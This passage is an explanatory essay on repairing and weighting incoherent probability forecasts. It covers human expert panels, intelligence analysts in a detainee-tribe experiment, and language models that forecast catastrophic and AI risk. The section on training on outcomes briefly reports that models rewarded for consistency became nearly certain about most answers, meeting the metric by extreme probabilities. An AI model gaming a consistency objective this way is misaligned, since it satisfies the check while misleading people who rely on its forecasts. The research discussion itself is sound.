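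*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) extended the approach to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people. It used coherence weighting, which gives more influence to people whose own answers are more coherent. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor had proposed this weighting in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty* (2009). The 2011 version can also give more weight to people whose answers are close to the group's consensus.

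Both kinds of weight have weaknesses. Weighting by coherence would give full credit to someone who assigns 50% to extinction and 50% to survival, even if those probabilities are inaccurate. Weighting by consensus reduces the influence of anyone with unusual views, including those who are right. This is a serious problem for a subject like AI risk, where experts disagree widely.

An analyst also has to decide how to measure each person's incoherence. One option is the distance from the person's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. If the bookmaker can trade one $100 ticket on each event in the first worked example, that profit is $6, which matches the six-point gap.

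People who answer more questions have more chances to contradict themselves, so these measures are fair only if everyone answers a similar set. Experts can also give a belief more weight by repeating it. Suppose the expert in the example adds that there is an 88% chance of no catastrophe. This follows from the 12%, so it contains no new information, but least squares counts the belief twice and the repaired total falls from 13.2% to 12.7%. Hess and Levine therefore look for methods that give the same result however an expert expresses their beliefs.

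### Which answer was wrong?

Least squares moves every answer by the same amount because it treats them all as equally reliable. If the expert is surer of some answers than others, the analyst can move the less certain ones further. Lindley and colleagues asked a subject for a range around each probability, then changed each probability in proportion to the square of its range's width.

In the first worked example, suppose the expert's range for the total is twice as wide as the range for each cause. The total then moves four times as far as each cause, rising to 15%. If the total's range is instead half as wide as each cause's, the total rises only to 12.4%. Choosing between these repairs requires information beyond the five probabilities.

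An analyst's confidence in a reconciled probability should also depend on whether the errors in the answers are independent. In another example from Lindley and colleagues, someone gives an energy crisis a 70% chance. But their other answers imply 65%, because they give it a 50% chance if new solar technology arrives and an 80% chance if it doesn't, and consider the two outcomes equally likely. The reconciled figure is 67%. If the errors are independent, this figure is three times as precise as the original 70%, measured by the inverse of the variance. If the errors are moderately correlated, the reconciled figure hardly changes but is only 1.5 times as precise, so the analyst should be much less confident in it.

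A shared bias can put the right answer outside the range that these repairs can produce. In Costello and Watts's noise model, random errors in recall inflate every small probability by nearly the same amount. The sum of the expert's four causes would then contain four such errors, and the stated total only one. If the expert's answers followed the model exactly, the six-point gap would equal three errors of two points each. Removing the noise would give 4.2%, 3.1%, 2.1% and 1.0% for the causes and 10.4% for the total. These answers are coherent, and the total is lower than both the expert's stated 12% and the 18% sum of the original causes.

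Support theory suggests a different correction. The expert may have overlooked some causes when judging the total, in which case the total should be closer to 18%. We can't determine from the numbers alone whether the expert overlooked causes when judging the total or overestimated their probabilities when judging them separately.

Lindley and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that probability theory can reveal an inconsistency but does not show how to remove it. They accept that asking the person to resolve the conflict would often work, but argue that a formal model makes clear what information is needed to resolve it, such as how reliable each answer is.

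Asking the expert about a conflict could reveal, for instance, that they meant the total to cover only the years to 2050. But an expert who sees a conflict may change whichever number is easiest, and interviewing 16,000 people about each of their contradictions is impractical.

Asking an AI system again is much cheaper than asking experts again. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests both least squares and asking again on AI forecasts. Least squares made the forecasts perfectly consistent but hardly improved their Brier scores. In the other approach, GPT-5.1 was given its original probabilities and the rules connecting them, and reconsidered all its answers together. It was instructed not to make arbitrary changes just to remove a conflict.

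With human experts, an interviewer can use the formulas to prepare for the second conversation. The interviewer could show the expert in the example that 10.4%, 13.2% and 18% are all possible totals, and explain the assumption behind each. If the expert then remembers a cause they left out of the total, that is a much better reason to choose 18% than the distance between two sets of numbers.

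## Intelligence analysts: does repairing inconsistency improve accuracy?

The right repair is certain to lower the total Brier penalty, but in the first worked example the reduction was at most 3%. To measure how much repair improves real people's answers, researchers need questions with known correct probabilities. Several researchers have asked such questions of intelligence analysts, who judge probabilities as part of their job and whose employers train them in methods meant to prevent faulty reasoning.

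David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, first studied students. *Are risk assessments of a terrorist attack coherent?* (2005) compared undergraduates' forecasts of terrorism with forecasts of terrorism by Al Qaeda and by people unconnected to it. Every attack is one kind or the other. On average, the probabilities for the two kinds added up to 2.4 times the probability for terrorism as a whole, as if someone had given terrorism a 10% chance and the two kinds a combined 24%.

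Overlap between the two kinds can't explain this ratio. Neither kind can be more probable than the whole, so their probabilities can add up to at most twice that of the whole.

*Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* uses a test of whether a person's probability estimates contradict each other. Participants estimate the chance that each of ten events, such as dying in a terrorist attack, will happen to them within one year and within five. They get a point for each pair of answers that obeys the rules for time horizons, nested events or complements, up to 20 points. Someone who answered 50% to every question would get full marks, despite claiming an even chance of dying in a terrorist attack within a year.

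### Four tribes and a detainee

Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published the main experiment on analysts in 2018. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months of experience on average, a fictional case about a detainee from a region with two friendly and two hostile tribes. The four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts read how common each of 12 attributes was in each tribe, and which attributes the detainee had. For example, the detainee was under 40, as were only 10% of people in the smallest tribe.

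Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the correct answer. If the attributes are independent within each tribe, we can multiply each tribe's share of the population by the share of its members who match the detainee on each attribute in turn, then rescale the four results to add up to 100%. The resulting probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which American and British government handbooks recommend, and had to use it. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The hypothesis with the fewest negative points is judged the most likely. Positive ratings are ignored, so a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one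 rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH also has no step for considering how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that it will therefore depart from Bayes' theorem when the hypotheses start out far from equally likely.

| | Correct | Without ACH | With ACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for the four tribes | 100% | 154% | 177% |
| Sum for "friendly" and "hostile" | 100% | 98% | 95% |
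| Average error per tribe, in percentage points | 0 | 21 | 26 |

The sums follow the pattern support theory predicts, as the Tel Aviv doctors' sums did. But here each analyst gave all six answers on the same page, so individual analysts contradicted themselves. The analysts with ACH were less coherent and less accurate, though with 25 people in each group the differences could be due to chance. ACH did make them much better at rating how useful each piece of evidence was, but that didn't improve their probabilities.

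Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into steps, and found that neither made the answers more accurate. When two clues were perfectly correlated, so that the second added nothing, people using ACH tended to count both as separate evidence. They did so even more when the researchers made the repetition easier to notice.

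The layout of the grid may be part of the problem. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* suggests that putting hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns may work better. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, think defenders of such techniques are probably wrong to say, as they often do, that an imperfect method is better than none. The results of the analysts who used their own judgment in the tribe experiment give this view some support.

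### What the repair added

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami then adjusted each analyst's answers for the four tribes by least squares to make them coherent. This reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, or by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Averaging only two or three analysts achieved most of the gain from averaging.

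These improvements are large but look less impressive when compared with some simpler ways of answering. The researchers calculated the errors from answering with random numbers. The errors in the two fixed-answer rows follow from the correct probabilities.

| Answers for the four tribes | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts' original answers | 23 |
| Random numbers, repaired | 21 |
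| Analysts' answers, repaired | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |
| Average of all 50 analysts' repaired answers | 9 |

Repair reduced the error of random numbers by 36%, slightly more than it reduced the analysts' error. The detainee belonged to exactly one of the four tribes, so the four answers should have averaged 25%, but the analysts' averaged about 41%. Lowering the answers was almost bound to help, whatever the analysts knew about the tribes. Even after the repair, a typical analyst did slightly worse than someone who ignored all the evidence and wrote 25% four times. Someone who copied the population shares from the question would have done nearly as well as all 50 analysts together.

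Averaging also makes random answers more accurate, because the average of many repaired random answers approaches 25% for every tribe. But the analysts' averages contained real information too, since they ranked the four tribes more accurately as the groups grew, which averages of random answers did not.

The size of the gain also depended on the repair method. Dividing each analyst's answers by their sum, which preserves their proportions, would have reduced the error to 13 points instead of 15. The experiment had only one set of correct answers, so it can't show which method is better in general.

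### Giving coherent people more weight

Repair changes people's answers, whereas coherence weighting changes how much each person counts in the average. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami used the formula

weight = e^(−5*d*)

where *d* is the distance between a person's stated probabilities, written as decimals, and the nearest coherent set. To find *d*, we square each change that the repair makes, add up the squares and take the square root. A coherent person has a distance of zero and a weight of 1. The number 5 sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

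Here are three invented analysts who judge the four tribes:

| | Stated answers | Distance | Weight | Third tribe, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10%, 20%, 40%, 30% | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Analyst 2 | 20%, 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.10 | 0.61 | 35% |
| Analyst 3 | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 25% |

An ordinary average gives the third tribe 33%. The weighted average gives it 37.5%, because Analyst 3 has almost no weight. People who write 50% to mean "I don't know" contradict themselves when there are four possibilities but not when there are two. An organizer who wants to use these weights should therefore ask about at least three possibilities.

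In the tribe experiment, the coherence-weighted average was slightly less accurate than the equally weighted one, so all of the improvement came from repair and ordinary averaging. By contrast, weighting helped in a 2013 study by Karvetski, Mandel and two colleagues, in which participants judged answers to general-knowledge questions, such as who first walked on the moon. Repair made the judgments more accurate, and weighting the repaired judgments by coherence brought a further substantial gain.

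The difference probably arises because every analyst had all the relevant facts about the tribes on the page, whereas in a quiz some people know the answer and others are guessing. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was first on the moon will give Armstrong nearly 100% and Buzz Aldrin nearly 0%, while someone who is guessing might give each of them 60%. Coherence then helps to identify the people who know, which repair alone can't do.

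In 2019, Fan, Budescu and colleagues applied coherence weighting both to ordinary probabilities and to judgments of how many times likelier one event is than another. In *The wisdom of the coherent*, published online in 2023, Collins, Mandel and colleagues studied how this weighting can improve accuracy. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein propose measuring coherence to identify superior forecasters. This would be especially useful for long-range questions, because an organizer could choose the forecasters without waiting for any outcomes.

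### Teaching analysts to draw the problem

Training can prevent some contradictions. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) tested 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school before and after a short tutorial.

The trainees judged how likely a person was to belong to each of two equally large groups. In one problem, the person had an attribute shared by 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B. A common mistake is to confuse the chance that a member of Group A has the attribute with the chance that someone with the attribute is in Group A. People who make this mistake answer 42% for Group A and 2% for Group B, which add up to 44% instead of 100%.

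The tutorial taught trainees to draw a tree of imaginary people. Out of 1,000 people, 500 are in each group. Of those, 210 in Group A and 10 in Group B have the attribute. The person in question is one of these 220, so the chance of Group A is 210/220, or about 95%, and the chance of Group B is about 5%.

The two probabilities added up to 91% on average before the tutorial and 99% afterwards, and the answers were closer to the correct ones after the tutorial. Excluding three trainees who had mostly answered 50% for both groups, the share whose answers added up to 100% on all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%. Trainees also had to say which group they thought the person belonged to. The share who at least once chose the group they had just called less likely fell from nearly half to 17%.

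The study had no control group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The tutorial also told trainees that the two answers must add up to 100%, and the second test came immediately afterwards. But in earlier experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, people trained with such diagrams still did as well after five weeks or three months, while people who had learned the formula had forgotten much of it.

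Repairing the answers would have worked less reliably. Least squares turns 42% and 2% into 70% and 30%, which are coherent but far from the correct 95% and 5%. Dividing 42% and 2% by their sum happens to give the correct answer, because the two groups are the same size.

Training has also improved forecasts of real events. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a module on probability and common biases in four years of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. The module took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. Because the tournaments scored forecasts about world politics against actual outcomes, this is better evidence of practical value than the tribe experiment. But Mandel and Tetlock caution that a method that works in a tournament might not work as well in an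 intelligence agency.

### Are coherent people more accurate?

Gigerenzer and others argue that coherence has little practical value, because a rule of thumb can work well in its usual setting without obeying the rules of probability. One of their main examples is the economists whose consistency about cancer tests was unrelated to their accuracy. Another study found that doctors with more expertise estimated heart patients' risks more accurately but contradicted themselves no less.

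In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) used a more powerful test to look for a link between the two. They recruited 186 poker players from a forum for online professionals and 82 people with little or no experience of the game. Participants estimated how often, in 1,000 deals, the first three shared cards in Texas hold'em would have a given pattern, such as three different suits. Each set of questions covered three patterns, exactly one of which must occur, so the estimates should have added up to 1,000. Participants also answered the same questions about coloured balls in an urn.

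Perfectly accurate answers are always coherent, so coherence and accuracy can appear related if both scores come from the same answers. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by correlating people's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. Of the 90 correlations they calculated across novices, amateurs and experts, 68 were significantly positive and none was significantly negative. The experts were also more coherent and more accurate than the other groups.

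The link also appeared among novices, so skill at poker doesn't seem to explain it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some people imagine more cases before they answer, perhaps because they have more mental capacity or try harder. In their sampling model, imagining more cases makes estimates both more accurate and more coherent.

They used the same model to simulate the study of economists. It predicted a correlation of 0.09 between coherence and accuracy, which a study of that size had only about a 21% chance of detecting. The original result is therefore weak evidence that there is no link. But even if the model is right, differences in coherence account for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, so someone choosing among those economists for advice would gain almost nothing by picking the most coherent one.

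An earlier study of sports forecasting was more encouraging. 35 students forecast matches at the 1989 World Snooker Championship, and the more coherent students tended to pick more winners. Two of the three measures of coherence would have shown a positive correlation even for random answers. The third would not have, and it showed a correlation of 0.39. Superforecasters are also more coherent than ordinary forecasters on unrelated probability tasks. But they have above-average intelligence scores and high motivation, either of which could explain both their coherence and their accuracy.

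### From tribes to catastrophes

The correct probabilities in the tribe experiment ran from 8% to 46%, so an answer of 25% could not be very wrong. If they had been 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, answering 25% for all four tribes would have been off by an average of 36 points instead of 13.5. Repairing the analysts' answers also relied on the undisputed fact that the detainee belonged to exactly one tribe, whereas an expert's total probability of extinction is itself an uncertain judgment.

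Coherence weighting barely penalizes contradictions between small probabilities. Under the formula above, an expert who gives 60% to an event and 50% to a wider event that includes it keeps 70% of a coherent expert's weight. An expert who gives 1% to extinction and 0.1% to a wider catastrophe that includes extinction keeps 97%, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten. Measuring distance in log-odds would penalize the second expert more, but the organizer would then have to decide how steeply weights should fall as incoherence grows, and would need outcomes of rare events to choose well.

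It is also unclear what coherence would reveal about an expert on extinction. In a quiz, coherence can identify people who know the answer, but nobody knows the probability of extinction. Zhu and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the link between coherence and accuracy where uncertainty can't be measured, and that differences in people's sources of information could weaken it.

Weighting forecasters by coherence could settle a disagreement for the wrong reason. In the 2024 nuclear survey, apparent errors were a bigger problem among the experts than among the superforecasters, so weighting would probably have moved a combined estimate from the experts' 5% towards the superforecasters' 1%. That would be an improvement if the superforecasters also understood nuclear war better, but they may just be more used to working with probabilities.

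Most disagreement about rare disasters is also too large for repairing incoherence to matter much. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports that estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion. Two estimates that far apart can each belong to a coherent set of judgments, so repair would not necessarily bring them closer together.

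The tree diagrams are easier to apply to catastrophic risks, because they need no record of past outcomes. An expert could draw a tree that divides 10,000 imaginary futures into 1,000 with a great-power war and 9,000 without, then write down how many on each branch end in catastrophe. If the numbers are 300 with the war and 180 without, the overall risk has to be 480 in 10,000, or 4.8%. The expert would still have to decide whether 300 catastrophes in 1,000 wars is a reasonable estimate.

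## Language models that forecast catastrophic risk

Coherence checks require extra questions, which experts have little time to answer. Participants in the 2024 nuclear survey already spent a median of nine hours on it. Language models can answer thousands of linked questions, and some now forecast catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that shows four leading models' forecasts and the median forecast.

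At the launch in September 2026, the four models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads the sources it picks and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to the project's home page, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

The main questions are about the chance that an event kills at least a tenth of humanity, by dates ranging from six months away to the end of the century. One version covers events with any cause, and another only those with AI as the proximate cause. Other questions cover disempowerment by AI and smaller harms, such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel of experts answered similar questions about catastrophes.

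| Event | Who answered | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI catastrophe | Experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe | Models | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any catastrophe | Experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

For 2050 and later, the models' estimates are about two to three times the experts'. The models' estimates also differ from each other. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5's estimate was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the other two estimates must have been at least 4.5% each.

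The medians pass the basic checks, since they rise with time and the AI figures never exceed the totals. But subtracting the AI figures from the totals leaves 0.03% for catastrophes from other causes within 12 months, 0.63% by the end of 2030 and 6.7% by 2100. The yearly risk from those causes would be about 0.03% in the first year, 0.18% from late 2027 to 2030, and 0.09% for the rest of the century. It's hard to see why the risk from nuclear war and natural pandemics should rise sixfold after a year and then halve after 2030. People using AI to make weapons might explain some of the rise, if those attacks don't count as caused by AI. The pattern could also come from using medians, because the difference between two medians can differ from the median difference even if each model is coherent.

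AIRO's conditional questions allow a cleaner check. Each model forecasts the best score that any AI system will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. It then forecasts the risks twice, once assuming the score is above its median forecast and once assuming it is below. Because the forecast is a median, the model gives each case a 50% chance, so the two conditional risks must average to the overall risk. A model that gives 0.5% overall and 0.7% for a high score must give 0.3% for a low one.

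The Institute bases its case for trusting these forecasts partly on ForecastBench, its benchmark of forecasting questions, where a model matched superforecasters in July 2026. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that researchers need more rigorous tests before they can be confident in models' forecasting abilities.

### Two hundred models, one opinion

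Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 AI researcher survey's broad question about extinction or disempowerment. The models' median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers.

Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If the models are repeating people's views, 241 similar answers aren't 241 separate judgments, and an analyst who averaged them with the researchers' answers would partly count the researchers' views twice.

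Answers also varied when Kauk asked the same model the question five times at the same setting. These differences made up nearly half of the variation in single answers. Random variation alone can therefore make a model's answers inconsistent, so a useful test has to allow for some noise.

### Scoring a contradiction by its profit

Paleka and Sudhir measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks the rules by treating the probabilities as opening prices in an automated market. If the prices conflict, a trader can move them in a way that earns money whatever happens. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event with stated probability *a* and its opposite with stated probability *b*, it is

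Score = −2 × ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The score is zero if the two probabilities add up to 100%. Otherwise it depends on both the size of the gap and where it lies.

| Event | Opposite | Gap from 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 0.010 |
| 89% | 1% | 10 points | 0.057 |
| 6% | 96% | 2 points | 0.002 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 0.005 |

This score suits rare events better than counting percentage points, because it penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. But Paleka and Sudhir count a set as a failure only if it scores at least 0.01. A forecaster who gives 1% to extinction and 99.9% to survival would pass, although the second answer implies a risk ten times lower than the first. Anyone using the score for extinction forecasts would need a lower threshold.

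The full test has ten rules, including those for complements, nested events and conditional probabilities. It also checks that a reworded question gets the same answer. A language model writes the linked questions. Given two events, for example, it writes one question about both happening and another about at least one happening. Further model calls discard question sets with faulty logic and unrelated pairs, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. The forecaster then answers each question separately.

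Models with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities, but weak for other rules. A more capable model may do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that removing contradictions makes a model more accurate. Paleka and Sudhir tested this by building a forecaster that generated linked questions and adjusted its answers until a bettor could no longer profit from contradictions among them. The adjustment reduced violations of the rules it used, but not of the other rules, and it did not make the forecasts more accurate.

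### Fifteen models and a hundred stock days

Testing one rule at a time can miss contradictions that involve many answers. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the Dutch book theorem guarantees that a search over every possible combination of bets will find any contradiction.

Andrews and Sarkar ran this search on 15 models. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the next day's return into four ranges. These ranges can form 14 events, such as "the lowest range" or "either of the middle two", and the model judged each event in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

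In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to the return falling in two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% to it falling in either, which is 3.33 points more than the sum of the two. A trader who splits one dollar of bets equally over the three events can make a guaranteed profit of a third of that gap, or about 1.1 cents.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked in largely the same order on both measures.

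Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B showed how much depends on the way of asking:

- Asking about all 14 events in one session removed nearly all the incoherence.
- Adding a news headline about the company increased it, although a headline is real information.
- Irrelevant remarks from the user increased it too, in one case about tenfold. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had an effect, much as arbitrary numbers shifted people's estimates of nuclear war in the 1980s.

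Random noise explains little of this model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repeats. Averaging the repeats reduced it only slightly.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times the figure for the next day.

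### Repair that reads the reasons

The nearest coherent set of probabilities depends only on the forecaster's numbers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, by Kate Yuan, Rohan Alur and two colleagues, tests whether a language model can repair incoherent forecasts better by also reading the forecaster's reasons.

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Least squares moves both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the right answers are 50% and 40%, but makes the first one worse if they are 40% and 30%. The forecaster's written reasons may help to tell these cases apart. One forecast might rest on the party's internal politics and the other on polls and the economy, and someone who reads both explanations can combine the evidence.

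The method first has a language model write the opposite of each question, a chain of narrower and wider versions, and, for some questions, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The original question and its variants form a cluster of about seven. Another model checks the logic, and the researchers found no errors in 150 approved sets that they reviewed by hand. Next, GPT-5.1 searches the web, forecasts each question separately, and gives its reasons. Finally, a smaller model reads the whole cluster and revises every probability.

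The researchers trained the smaller model on ForecastBench questions with known answers, rewarding it about equally for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. They then tested it on 1,587 newer questions. Its Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and consistency violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule. The table compares this method with others and with versions of itself that leave out one component.

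| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations, complements and partitions | Change in violations, nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| Least squares | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 given the rules but no reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Full method without written reasons | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |
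| Full method without linked questions | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% |
| Full method without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% |

Without the written reasons, the smaller model removed almost as many contradictions but lost most of the gain in accuracy, and did about as well as least squares. Least squares is guaranteed to reduce the total penalty over a cluster, but not the penalty on the original questions alone, which were the only ones the researchers scored.

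A version without linked questions, which used ten separate attempts at the same question along with their reasons, was almost as accurate as the full method, and the difference was well within chance. The better accuracy therefore came mainly from reading the reasons. Comparing logically related questions hardly improved accuracy, but it mattered for consistency. Averaging ten forecasts also achieved much of the gain in accuracy, and the full method's advantage over averaging was not statistically significant.

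GPT-5.1's original forecasts also showed a framing effect. Their Brier score was about 16% worse when the researchers asked whether an event would *not* happen than when they asked whether it would, although nearly all the events were the same in both sets of questions.

### Training on outcomes

A model might also become more consistent just by learning to forecast well. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site. They rewarded it for correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not for consistency. They then gave it Paleka and Sudhir's test, with questions that run up to 2028.

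The average profit score fell by 15%. (The paper's main text gives 44%, but its detailed results show 15%.) Violations fell by 75% for the rule about two events both happening and by 67% for the nesting rule, but rose by 46% for the rule about an event and its opposite. The average score on that last rule rose from 0.043, equivalent to answers of 50% and 70%, to 0.063, equivalent to answers of 50% and 74%.

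Chandak and colleagues don't explain the setback. The model may have had little practice at estimating the chance that an event won't happen, because nearly all the training questions asked for a short answer, such as a name, and the chance that the answer was right.

Rewarding consistency directly is risky because a model can become consistent by giving extreme probabilities. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models against an opponent that looked for profitable bets exploiting contradictions in their probabilities. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, had almost no contradictions after training, but it became nearly certain about most of its answers. A model that always gave extinction a probability of 0% and survival 100% would also pass every consistency test.

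### What human panels could borrow

Organizers of expert surveys could use the automatic questions now. One language model could write the opposite and a wider version of every question, another could check the logic, and each expert could answer one or two of the extra questions, chosen at random. This would give an estimate of how common contradictions are across the panel without exhausting the experts with seven versions of every question.

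The timing of linked questions would matter more for experts than it does for models. A model in a new session has no memory of its previous answer, but an expert may remember writing 4% for extinction and put down 96% for survival without thinking again. The two answers would be coherent but wouldn't show how firmly the expert holds the view. Organizers could separate the linked questions by several days.

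Many panels already collect experts' written reasons for their forecasts, and a language model could compare these reasons across each expert's answers. If an expert puts the risk from pandemics at 5% but never mentions pandemics when explaining their estimate of the total risk, the model could flag the omission and leave any correction to the expert. This check wouldn't rely on the model's own estimate of pandemic risk.

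The training is much harder to transfer. Yuan and colleagues' model could learn which reasons to weight more heavily because the questions had answers, and the test questions were about matters such as elections, share prices and economic statistics that were settled within months. Questions about extinction have no such answers, and a model that can identify a good argument about next month's inflation may not identify one about AI in 2100. The 9.3% gain is also an average over ordinary questions, many with probabilities far from zero, so it doesn't show whether the method could distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.
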